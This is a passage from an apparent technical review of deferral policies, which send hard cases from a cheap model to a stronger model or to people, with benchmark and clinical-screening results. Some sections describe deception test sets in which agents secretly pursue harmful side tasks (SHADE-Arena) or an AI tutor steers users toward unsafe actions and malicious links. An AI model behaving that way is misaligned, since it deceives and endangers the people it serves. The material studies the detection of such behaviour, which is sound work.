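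These gains overstate what confidence contributes. Suppose one model costs 1 cent per question, another costs 10 cents, and the budget is 5 cents per question. A single-model policy has to use the cheaper model and leave most of the budget unspent. A cascade can use the rest by sending some questions to the better model, but so could a policy that picks those questions at random. In Bouchard's tests, the two-model cascades cost more than the single models by an average of 35% to 60% of the budget.

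Cascades had their largest gain on SimpleQA, even though low confidence was no better than chance at identifying the questions where a stronger model would correct a wrong answer (AUROC of 0.49, averaged over pairs of models). On TriviaQA, the average AUROC was 0.76. Much of the SimpleQA gain therefore probably came from using more of the budget, while choosing the right questions to hand over probably accounted for a much larger share of the gain on TriviaQA.

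Adding more models hardly helped. Bouchard compared a two-model limit with limits of three, four and five models for each score on each benchmark, making 135 comparisons. In 118 of them, the higher limit didn't improve average accuracy on new questions, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. The search often chose three-model cascades, but only 7.5% of questions on MMLU and fewer than 0.1% on LiveCodeBench reached the third model.

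Overfitting only partly explains why a third model adds so little. Even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, which favors longer cascades, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget. Changing the price gaps between models also made little difference. An operator with ordinary confidence scores can reasonably start with two models and focus on choosing the pair.

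### When all the models struggle with the same questions

Bouchard simulated scores to test whether a better score would make a third model worthwhile. The first set reflected only whether the current model had answered correctly, plus noise. At an AUROC of 0.9, well above the 0.63 to 0.80 of the real scores, allowing a third model improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

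Bouchard then added to the scores a measure of each question's general difficulty, the error rate of the other seven models. After each change, Bouchard adjusted the scores to keep the first model's AUROC, which measures how well they separate its right and wrong answers, at 0.9. An operator who looked only at that AUROC would not have noticed the changes.

The table compares scores with no shared difficulty to scores with the most shared difficulty the simulation allowed. The middle columns cover the first model's decision to defer. "AUROC for later answers" measures how well the first model's score predicts whether the rest of the cascade will be right.

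| Benchmark | AUROC for later answers | Gain over random deferral, points | Gain from a third model, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 → 0.89 | 4.5 → 1.4 | +0.81 → −0.15 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 → 0.91 | 5.7 → 2.0 | +1.07 → −0.04 |
| MATH | 0.67 → 0.93 | 3.9 → −1.1 | +0.44 → −0.05 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 → 0.79 | 3.2 → −1.8 | +0.57 → −0.08 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 → 0.89 | 5.3 → −0.1 | −0.07 → −0.03 |

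The benefit of the third model disappeared, and on three benchmarks the first model's deferrals became worse than random ones. That seems odd for a score with an AUROC of 0.9, but Bouchard's identity, which subtracts a term for the delegate from a term for the first model, shows how it happens. Take the cheapest and the best model on MATH, which are right 14.5% and 81.8% of the time. With AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.93, the average gain over random deferral is

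0.145 × 0.855 × 0.40 − 0.818 × 0.182 × 0.43 = 0.050 − 0.064 = −0.014,

a loss of 1.4 points. The first model gets nearly everything wrong, so there is little need to search for its errors. A score based on shared difficulty starts with the questions that defeat both models, while a random choice includes plenty that the delegate can answer. If the AUROC for the delegate's answers were 0.67, the same pair would gain 2.4 points.

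The simulation is limited because Bouchard built the scores from the correct answers, which no real system has, and because the results with shared difficulty come from a single random draw. Two-model cascades also kept some advantage over the best single model within the budget throughout, though part of it comes from using the budget more fully. Operators can still use the result as a check by calculating the AUROC of the first model's score twice on the pilot sample, once for the correctness of the first model's answers and once for the correctness of the delegate's.

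### Spending more on the hardest tasks

On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the delegate's advantage grows with task difficulty. *Inference-Time Distillation* used GPT-4.1-mini as the first model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the delegate, and it deferred single steps instead of whole tasks. At each step, GPT-4.1-mini proposed three actions, and if a checking model judged that they weren't equivalent, Claude chose the action. GPT-4.1-mini also saw examples of how Claude had handled similar steps in other tasks.

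| Difficulty rating | Tasks | GPT-4.1-mini alone, no examples | Cascade with examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 51% | 91% | 96% |
| 2 | 48 | 29% | 70% | 85% |
| 3 | 63 | 6% | 43% | 71% |

The researchers report that the whole system solved 66% of tasks at 29% of Claude's cost, 28 points more than the 38% solved by random deferral at the same cost. But the examples account for most of the difference. GPT-4.1-mini with examples and no deferral solved 55% of tasks at 15% of Claude's cost, 17 points more than random deferral.

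A fairer comparison would keep the examples and hand whole tasks to Claude at random until the cost reaches 29%. Interpolating between the reported results, this would complete about 60% of tasks. Deferring when the proposed actions disagree therefore seems to add about 6 points, or ten of the 168 tasks. That gain is useful, but the sample is too small to measure it precisely.

Choosing tasks by difficulty rating shows a smaller advantage over choosing them at random. Sending Claude all the hardest tasks solved 78% of tasks overall, while sending it random tasks from the cascade would solve about 76% for the same money. The ratings do identify the tasks where Claude helps most, since its lead over the cascade grows from 5 to 28 points as rated difficulty rises. But those tasks are also more expensive. The hardest level makes up 38% of the tasks, and handing it over raised costs by 42% of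 Claude's total bill, compared with about 27% if the tasks had cost the average amount.

In software repair, however, delegating the hardest tasks can work worse than delegating at random. *Not All Errors Are Equal* ranked 16 public coding systems by how many SWE-bench Lite tasks each had solved, then treated the bottom four as the cheap option and the top four as the expensive one. Each policy could send a quarter of the 300 tasks to the expensive option. Choosing those tasks at random solved 18.0% of the tasks on average, while choosing the hardest ones, as measured by how many of the 16 systems had failed them, solved 5.4%.

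Delegating the hardest tasks first was far worse than delegating at random. All 16 systems had failed on 76 of the tasks, just over a quarter, so the whole budget went on tasks that even the best systems couldn't do. A policy that used hindsight to pick the tasks where the expensive systems had helped reached about 28%, so choosing better tasks to delegate could have improved the result a lot.

On 150 MATH problems, the expensive model helped most on the hard ones. Accuracy rose from 65.3% with the cheap model to 82.3% with the expensive one, and choosing between the models by problem difficulty was the best practical policy.

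A router can instead predict how much the larger model would improve the result. Moslem and Kelleher describe a translation router, RouteLMT, that does this from the small model's internal representation of the source text. For software repair, two language models failed to predict from the bug report alone how much a better agent would help. The correlation between their predictions and the true improvement was between −0.07 and 0.05. A model's assessment of a failed first patch was more informative, predicting whether further attempts would succeed with an AUROC of about 0.65. That is modest, but it favours trying the cheaper model first over routing on the bug report.

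### When some errors cost more than others

*Not All Errors Are Equal* is mainly about a different way to choose which tasks to delegate, by the harm an error would do. For example, a faulty database migration can destroy data, which is worse than a wrong log message that may annoy someone. The optimal rule then multiplies the delegate's advantage on a task, Δ, by the harm from an error, w.

The researchers couldn't predict Δ, so they ranked tasks by w alone. A small language model read each bug report and rated the consequences of failure as 0, 1 or 2. It gave the top rating to 39 of the 44 tasks that a reference model, which could also see the correct fix, rated as most serious.

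| How a quarter of the tasks were chosen | Success on the most serious tasks | Success on all tasks | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest first | 6.8% | 5.4% | 268 |
| At random | 19.4% | 18.0% | 231 |
| Most serious first | 51.1% | 18.4% | 210 |

Choosing tasks by seriousness cut the cost of errors by about 9% compared with random choice, and by 21.8%, the figure the researchers emphasize, compared with the hardest-first policy. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit came from succeeding on more serious tasks and fewer trivial ones. Choosing by seriousness also cut the cost of errors by about 10% compared with random choice when a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent made eight attempts at the chosen tasks and one at the others, so the result wasn't just due to using stronger systems.

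Choosing by consequence also depends on variation between tasks, but in the harm an error would cause. BIRD, a test of writing database queries, had little such variation. Only 3 of the 150 questions got the top rating, and choosing by consequence reduced the harm from errors by about 1% compared with random choice, although the expensive model was 9 points more accurate. When GPT-4o rated the same questions, it gave medical and financial queries higher ratings, and the reduction grew to about 4%. The same problem occurs when a rater marks almost everything as serious. On a set of database-related bugs, one strict model gave most tasks the top rating, and choosing by consequence did no better than random choice.

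Delegation failed on FinQA, a set of questions about company finances, for a different reason. The small model scored 66.2%, while one larger model scored 64.2% and another gained only 1.1 points. All the policies did about as well as choosing tasks at random, because it hardly mattered which tasks went to the larger model.

On MATH, the researchers also assigned made-up penalties to errors, unrelated to difficulty. Choosing which problems to hand over by difficulty was better on average when the largest penalty was 10 times the smallest. At 30 times, choosing by penalty was slightly better. For ordinary workloads, a single threshold may be good enough unless the penalties for errors differ by roughly that factor.

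### A larger delegate that is less accurate

The larger model isn't always more accurate. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to determine from reports of randomized medical trials whether a treatment significantly increased, significantly decreased or didn't significantly change an outcome relative to a comparison. The larger model it could hand questions to was Gemma 4 31B, a general model nearly eight times as large, which hadn't been trained for this task and ran with its reasoning mode off. On 1,218 test questions, the small model was right 92.7% of the time and Gemma 87.5%.

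The small model's confidence score was excellent by the usual measures. Its expected calibration error was 1.7%. The 35% of answers with the highest confidence contained no errors, and the top 80% had an error rate of only 2.6%. Yet deferring the rest to Gemma made the system worse:

| Share deferred | By lowest confidence | At random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
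| 20% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 30% | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 90.1% |

Converted to counts, these percentages show that handing over the least confident tenth of questions gained a net 8 right answers, while handing over the next tenth lost 20. Across the least confident fifth, 243 questions, the small specialist model was right 179 times and Gemma, the generalist, 167 times. These questions were hard for both models, as in Bouchard's simulation, and Gemma had no overall advantage to offset this. Beyond 20%, choosing questions by low confidence did worse than choosing at random, because it selected questions on which the small model was unsure but still more reliable than Gemma.

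A rule trained to predict where Gemma would do better did no better than the plain threshold. It had little to learn from, since Gemma corrected the small model on only 37 of the test questions and was wrong on 100 that the small model got right. Delegation could still have improved accuracy, because a perfect rule would have reached 95.7%, but neither rule could identify those 37 questions.

Li decided not to defer any questions. The 0.7-point gain from deferring 10% of them could easily be chance, and an earlier version of the small model had lost accuracy at every deferral rate tested. Deferring 10% would also have increased computation by about 80%, because Gemma uses roughly eight times as much per question. Gemma might have been a better delegate with reasoning switched on or with training for the task. A delegate improves on the small model for the fifth of questions where the small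 model is least confident only if it answers more than 74% of them correctly, whatever its average accuracy.

### The results side by side

The measured gains below use different baselines, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Workload | Spread of difficulty for the first model | Delegate's advantage | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all tasks | Wide: solves 62%, 36% and 2% by rating | 15, 32 and 34 points | 16.4% fewer GPU-hours, with perfect tests |
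| SWE-bench Verified, easy tasks only | Narrow by rating, but 38% fail | 15 points | 33.5% fewer GPU-hours, with perfect tests |
| Bouchard's five benchmarks | Partly visible: AUROC of 0.63 to 0.80 | 25 to 67 points between the cheapest and best models | 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best affordable single model |
| AppWorld | Wide: solves 51%, 29% and 6% by rating, without examples | 45, 56 and 65 points | About 6 points over random deferral at equal cost, with examples |
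| SWE-bench Lite, hardest first | Wide, with a quarter of tasks unsolved by any system | None on the hardest tasks | 12.6 points worse than random choice |
| SWE-bench Lite, most serious first | The same tasks, with varied error costs | Large on serious tasks: 7% to 59% | Cost of errors 9% below random choice |
| BIRD, most serious first | Error costs nearly equal | 9 points | Cost of errors 1% below random choice |
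| FinQA | Not reported | −2 to +1 points | None |
| Medical trial reports | Wide: no errors in the most confident 35% | −5 points | +0.7 points at 10% deferred, −5.0 at 50% |

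## Results when a model hands cases to people

A model's mistakes overlap less with people's than with another model's, which makes people promising delegates. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to 416 people and two language models, one from the Claude Sonnet family and one from the Gemini family. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other, while a model's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with people's. On new questions, oracle deferral from one model to the other would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for oracle deferral from a model to people.

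Shared difficulty, which made some model cascades worse than random deferral, should therefore be less of a problem when the delegate is a person. But people are often less accurate than current models, and their accuracy depends on how the cases reach them.

### A small gain across many kinds of task

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual questions, reasoning over long texts and spotting deceptive AI assistants. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times. The researchers took its most common answer and averaged the confidence it stated when giving that answer. They also recruited 420 people online, who could search the web and consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI entirely. The human answer to each item was the majority view of three people.

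After dropping one source, the researchers used 40% of the remaining items to set thresholds and tested them on the other 952. The model alone got 68.9% right and people got 49.9%. The best rule for handing cases to people based on the model's confidence got 69.3%, four more correct answers than the model alone. Three of the four were in FACTS Search, whose questions need web searches, and one was in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

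Handing cases to people could correct few errors, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. People were 19 percentage points less accurate overall, so the model must have been right and people wrong on about 28% of items. Replacing the model's answer with people's on a random item was therefore about three times as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

Confidence was also poor at finding the 8.9%. Oracle deferral would have reached about 78%, so the best rule achieved roughly a twentieth of the possible gain. Confidence still had some value, since the rules Xu and colleagues tested deferred 1% to 7% of items, and deferring that many at random would have lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

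The problem was worst on the three deception datasets, where people and the model read transcripts and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring the model's confidence, and all had an AUROC of about 0.5. In one dataset, SHADE-Arena, agents secretly carry out a harmful task alongside their assigned work. The model was right on only 59% of these transcripts, but its confidence stayed high. People disagreed with it on 60% of them, so a better rule might have caught many errors.

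The type of case might be a better guide. In another deception dataset, Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor tries to get the user to do something unsafe. People caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as attempts to steer the conversation towards a researcher's email address, but they missed technical threats that the model caught, such as suspicious links disguised as learning materials. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup.

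Xu and colleagues found these patterns after seeing the results, and some are based on only a few items. Shi and colleagues later gave the patterns to a language model and had it choose between human and AI answers on new tasks. This method found more of the AI's errors than a rule based on agreement among repeated samples, but it also replaced more of the AI's correct answers. On the deception tasks, the two methods missed many of the same errors.

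#### Two extremes

Xu and colleagues dropped one source, SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 98.3% of them correctly, and people answered 81.7%. Oracle deferral could have added at most 1.7 points, and random deferral would have replaced many good answers with worse ones.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, is at the other extreme. The model got 19.3% right and people got 12.5%. The model made many errors, but people could seldom correct them. None of the rules for deferring to people working without AI help changed the score.

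The participants were lay people, and specialists might do much better on the expert questions. Xu and colleagues also tested only one model, which is now well behind the best. And the study was too small to detect an improvement of 0.4 points. The researchers estimate its statistical power at 5.4%, the chance that it would find a significant gain if deferral really added that much. A test at the usual 5% level would find a significant difference almost as often if deferral had no effect.

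### Why deferral worked for fact-checking

An earlier study of a single task found a clearer gain. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had a model and online raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. The model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. Having people judge the sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

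| | Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | Eight datasets (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Model, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Low-confidence share | 15% | 12% |
| Model, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Best result with deferral | 89.3% | 69.3% |

In both studies, the model's accuracy fell much more than people's on items where the model had low confidence. In the fact-checking study, the model's accuracy fell by 27 points and people's by 9, which put people ahead. In Xu and colleagues' study, the model's fell by 31 points and people's by 15, but people had started 19 points behind. The model was still slightly more accurate than people on those items, so deferring all of them to people would have made the results worse.

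In the fact-checking study, deferring the same number of sentences at random would have lowered accuracy to about 86.7%, which is 2.6 points below the accuracy of deferring by confidence. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new sentences. But deferring at a range of other thresholds below 0.74 was also more accurate than using the model alone.

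The task probably explains much of the difference between the studies. A person with a search engine can check a fact without special training. Xu and colleagues' results on FACTS Search fit this explanation. On the 20 test questions where the model was least confident, people got 45% right and the model got 30%, a difference of three questions, which matches the whole gain on that dataset.

### When people are nearly as accurate as the model

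A 19-point gap between people and the model would limit the accuracy of any deferral rule, but the gap in Shi and colleagues' study was only 2.8 points. They chose eight datasets related to AI safety, with 3,957 items in all, on which both people and models made many mistakes. The most common answer in groups of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and the Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%, so oracle deferral would have reached 78.0%.

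Delegation rules didn't work reliably. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, and pairing of people with a model. They picked the best rule for each combination using the test results, which should make the rules look better than they are. Even so, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

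The models' stated confidence was somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. One possible reason for the failure is that the researchers fitted each rule to all the training datasets together. A confidence of 80% can mean something different on a factual question than on a transcript of an agent's actions, and people's relative strengths also varied between tasks. The baseline was also hard to beat, because it used whichever of people or the model did better on each dataset. An operator with a good pilot sample could make that choice, but could easily choose wrong when the two are so close.

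### Mammograms with one reader or two

Most cases in medical screening are easy, and a few matter a great deal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, notes that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Many programmes have two radiologists read every exam, so a model that can identify the exams least likely to show cancer could save a lot of work.

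Researchers also tested deferral early on in medicine. In a 2019 study of retinal photographs, Raghu and colleagues argued that the choice of cases to automate depends on how likely the doctor and the algorithm are each to be wrong on a particular case. *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-enabled Diagnosis*, by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to rely on a diagnostic model or defer to a clinician.

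*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, a review, describes one study in which a model gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Giving exams with scores of 1 to 7 to one radiologist instead of two cut the workload by 32.6% without missing any cancers that screening had detected. Another study excluded exams with low scores before any radiologist saw them, which reduced the workload by 17% but excluded 1% of the exams that showed cancer.

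A large randomised trial in Sweden, called MASAI, then tested such an arrangement in a working programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. For half the women, two radiologists read each exam as usual. For the other half, software called Transpara estimated the risk of cancer in each exam. One radiologist read the exams with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

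About 90% of the exams in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is 1.1 readings per exam instead of 2, a 45% reduction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured reduction in reading workload of 44.2%.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
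| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates in the table. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detected, was 6.4 out of 6.4 + 1.55, or 80.5%, in the AI group. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity also rose among women with extremely dense breasts, from 60% to 71.1%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was the same in both groups.

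The trial mainly tested whether the new arrangement would miss more cancers, and it didn't. The 12% drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The rise in sensitivity was significant, but it came mostly from detecting more cancers at screening, and some of those might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

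These are the best results for patients of any study here, but the trial didn't test confidence-threshold delegation in the strict sense. A radiologist read every exam, so the model never decided a case alone. The score measured cancer risk, not the model's uncertainty, so even an exam the model classified as cancer with high confidence went to two readers. That makes sense when missing a cancer is far worse than spending a few minutes on another reading. The trial also can't separate the effect of assigning readers by risk from that of the decision support. Assigning readers by risk probably accounts for nearly all of the saved work, and the decision support may account for much of the extra detection.

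The Dutch arrangement goes further, because the model handles some exams without a radiologist, but the evidence for it doesn't yet include a trial.

### When to automate, when to defer and what to show

An operator who defers a case also has to decide whether the person should see the model's assessment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a method for making both decisions and tests it on fact-checking. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability x that a statement based on Wikipedia was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates and showed them to 1,501 people, who judged 30 statements each and could look things up.

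This gave them a curve, V(x), for how often people are right when the model's estimate is x. If the model decides alone, it calls a statement true when x is above one half and false otherwise, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The rule is then

let the model decide when max(x, 1 − x) > V(x), and defer otherwise.

When the model's estimate was 0.5, it could only guess, while people were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, the model did better alone than people did after seeing the estimate, so the best policy was to hand people only the statements in between.

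The same curve determines how much detail to show about the model's estimates. Suppose the model's estimate is 0.5 for one statement and 0.9 for another. Showing the exact numbers gives an average accuracy of ½V(0.5) + ½V(0.9), while showing "0.7" for both gives V(0.7). If the curve bends upwards, as it approximately did in this experiment, showing the exact numbers is at least as good. In other work the curve might not bend upwards, for example if people stop making an effort whenever the model seems sure, and hiding some of the detail can then be better.

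The researchers used the curve to predict the results of five policies and then tested them on new participants, who judged 40 statements each. The last row of the table is for comparison. Human time is averaged over all statements, including those the model decided.

| Who decides | What the person sees | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | no estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
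| Person | one of three rough estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Person | exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Model if confident, otherwise person | no estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Model if confident, otherwise person | exact estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Model | – | 73.3% | none |

Showing people the model's estimate on every statement made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the model alone. Deferring only the uncertain statements to people was more accurate and took less than half as much of their time. When the model handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its estimates on the rest made almost no difference, because an estimate near one half gives them little information.

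Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best possible way to combine each person's stated probability with the model's. It reached 75.3%, only slightly better than choosing either the person or the model to answer each statement.

The gain over the model alone was only 1.6 points, partly because the participants were amateurs. The statements also had some faulty labels. When the researchers checked 50 statements, they disagreed with three labels and had too little information to judge three more.

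### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People can give a model's answer too much or too little weight, and Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants gave it too little. The participants would have done better by copying the model on cases where it was confident. They fell short mainly because they were too sure of their own judgment, and 29% of the statements they marked as definitely false were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the participants' distrust of the model would have added only 0.1. In contrast, an earlier study found that radiologists judged their own evidence about right but gave the model too little weight.

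Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on the model, but only with certain displays. They divided raters into ten groups and gave nine of them different kinds of help with the sentences on which the model had low confidence. Raters who saw the model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did well when the verdict was right, but worse than raters with no help when it was wrong. Seeing the verdict with a confidence score was similarly harmful. The verdict alone had no statistically clear effect on how well raters did on sentences the model got wrong.

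The two studies' results may differ because their participants saw different information. Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw only a number, while the most harmful displays in Jain and colleagues' study included an argument. A written argument for a wrong answer can persuade people by giving them a reason to change their minds, which a probability alone does not.

The most useful display in Jain and colleagues' study showed only search results and quotations from web pages, without the model's verdict. It raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the model judged correctly and didn't lower it on the others. When people had this help with the deferred sentences, the whole system's accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% without it.

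Over-reliance is especially harmful under deferral, because the deferred cases are the ones the model is most likely to get wrong. Shi and colleagues found that when people saw three candidate answers from the model, with reasons and in random order, their overall accuracy barely changed, but their accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy at recognising unsafe plans by AI agents also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the changes. On some datasets, the model that helped people had no web search, while the comparison model did.

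Xu and colleagues also report over-reliance, but their evidence is weaker. They showed people the model's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident. Individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's main answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. When the main answer was wrong, people adopted one of the model's suggestions in 61% of cases, but they didn't do worse than without help.

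Another form of help, in which the model split each item into smaller questions, failed on every deception item in the low-confidence test set. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model wrote ten questions about gardening, the supposed subject of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

People can also help decide which cases the model should handle. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, notes that people generally lack the self-knowledge to delegate well. In *Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making* (2025), Min Hun Lee and Martyn Zhe Yu Tok tried to help them do so. Health professionals and students explored different confidence thresholds for a model that assesses stroke patients' rehabilitation exercises. Participants who saw an uncertainty score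 based on how close a case was to known examples made more correct decisions than those who saw ordinary probabilities. They reviewed the model's output before deciding, so the result is more about assistance than delegation.

### Effort, practice and a changed mix of cases

People adjust their effort from case to case, which a second model generally does not do. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model rated it as certainly true than when the model's estimate was 50%. The effect on the quality of their own information was small. It was clearest for statements the model rated as probably false, for which that information alone would have led to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often. Deferring by confidence avoids most of this problem because the model handles the cases on which people would make less effort.

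Agarwal and colleagues cite a larger effect from Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%.

People also improve with practice, which can change the value of a policy within months. In Jain and colleagues' study, individual raters working without help got 75.1% of all the sentences right in the first round, and raters from the same pool got 82.7% right in the last. Deferring to these practised raters, still without help, gave an accuracy of 90.3%, so part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice rather than the evidence. By then, showing raters the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the model's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

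Deferral also changes which cases people see. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, participants working without the model's help got 68.9% of all statements right, but only 64% of those on which the model was uncertain, so a threshold based on the 68.9% figure would be too high.

The share of each kind of answer can also differ between the deferred cases and the full set. In the experiment, 65% of all statements were true, compared with 57% of those that the model deferred without showing its estimate. Agarwal and colleagues told participants the 57% figure. Reviewers who don't know about such a change may keep relying on the original share and, in this case, accept too many false statements. The shift can be much larger in screening. If 6 exams in 1,000 show a cancer and the model defers a tenth of the exams, including nearly all of those with cancer, then nearly 60 in 1,000 deferred exams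 show a cancer.

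## Checking a deferral system in use

A threshold suits the tasks, first model and delegate that the operator tested, and any of these can change. A change in the mix of tasks may be enough to make it unreliable. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set thresholds for a 10% error limit on school science questions, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones. The error rate among the answers Qwen3-4B kept exceeded the limit in 11% of trials when the test questions had the same mix, and in 47% when half of them were hard. Salem and colleagues had used the model's own confidence to define difficulty, which could exaggerate the effect. But when they used a different model's confidence, the error rates of the three models they tested still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials.

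The opposite change causes unnecessary deferrals. With a threshold set on hard questions, the system deferred almost all the easy ones, although the model could have answered them all with an error rate of 0.8%.

Changing a model's prompt can also make its threshold unreliable. When Salem and colleagues switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate on kept answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold cut it to 6.7%, but the model then kept only 36% of the questions instead of 67%.

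Updates to the first model can shift its scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a filter set to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 15% after one update to the underlying language model, although its AUROC had hardly changed. Confidence can also stop being a reliable guide to accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, as in Rabanser and Papernot's tests with corrupted photographs.

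Delegates change too. People improve with practice, and the provider of a hosted model can update it at any time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares successive versions of models that grade essays. Grading severity changed in all five comparisons, and a standard measure of agreement clearly rose in two and clearly fell in two.

### When the first model improves

Suppose a new version of the first model in the mixed workload gets 90% of the 300 hard tasks right instead of 38%. It still gets 98% of the 700 easy tasks right, the delegate is still right 95% of the time, and the confidence score still ranks every hard task below every easy one.

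| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 80% | 95.6% |
| 30% deferred at random | 84.5% | 95.4% |
| 30% deferred by confidence | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Gain over the first model alone | 17.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Gain over random deferral | 12.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Deferrals per extra right answer | 1.8 | 20 |

The 300 deferrals used to add 171 right answers and now add 15. Deferring the hard tasks is therefore worthwhile only if an error is more than 20 times as bad as a deferral. If a later version got 96% of these tasks right, deferring them would make the system less accurate.

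An operator who watched only the system's overall accuracy would miss the first model's improvement on hard tasks, because overall accuracy is 97.1% both before and after. The delegate answers all the hard tasks either way, so the improvement doesn't change the final answers. To see it, the operator has to check the answers the first model gave before handing the tasks over.

Improving the first model can lower the system's accuracy if the threshold stays fixed. If the threshold is 0.7 and the new model's score is well calibrated, the hard tasks now score about 0.9 and the system stops deferring them. The deferral rate drops from 30% to zero, and accuracy falls from 97.1% to 95.6%. That may be a good trade if deferrals are expensive, but the operator should decide that deliberately by choosing the threshold again after each upgrade.

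*RADE* (2026) proposes testing updates by running the old and new versions on the same requests and counting how often the outcome changes, for example from answering to escalating. It recommends using both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. In the example above, the outcome changes for 30% of tasks with the fixed threshold but for none if the system always defers the lowest 30% of scores, so the operator also needs to compare accuracy.

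An update may be unsafe even when such a comparison finds no harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes an update that lowers a performance measure by 0.20, when the operator can tolerate a loss of 0.05 and the test has a standard error of 0.10. A rule that blocks an update only when the test detects harm would release this one 56% of the time. A rule that requires evidence that the loss is tolerable would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

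### Four checks in order

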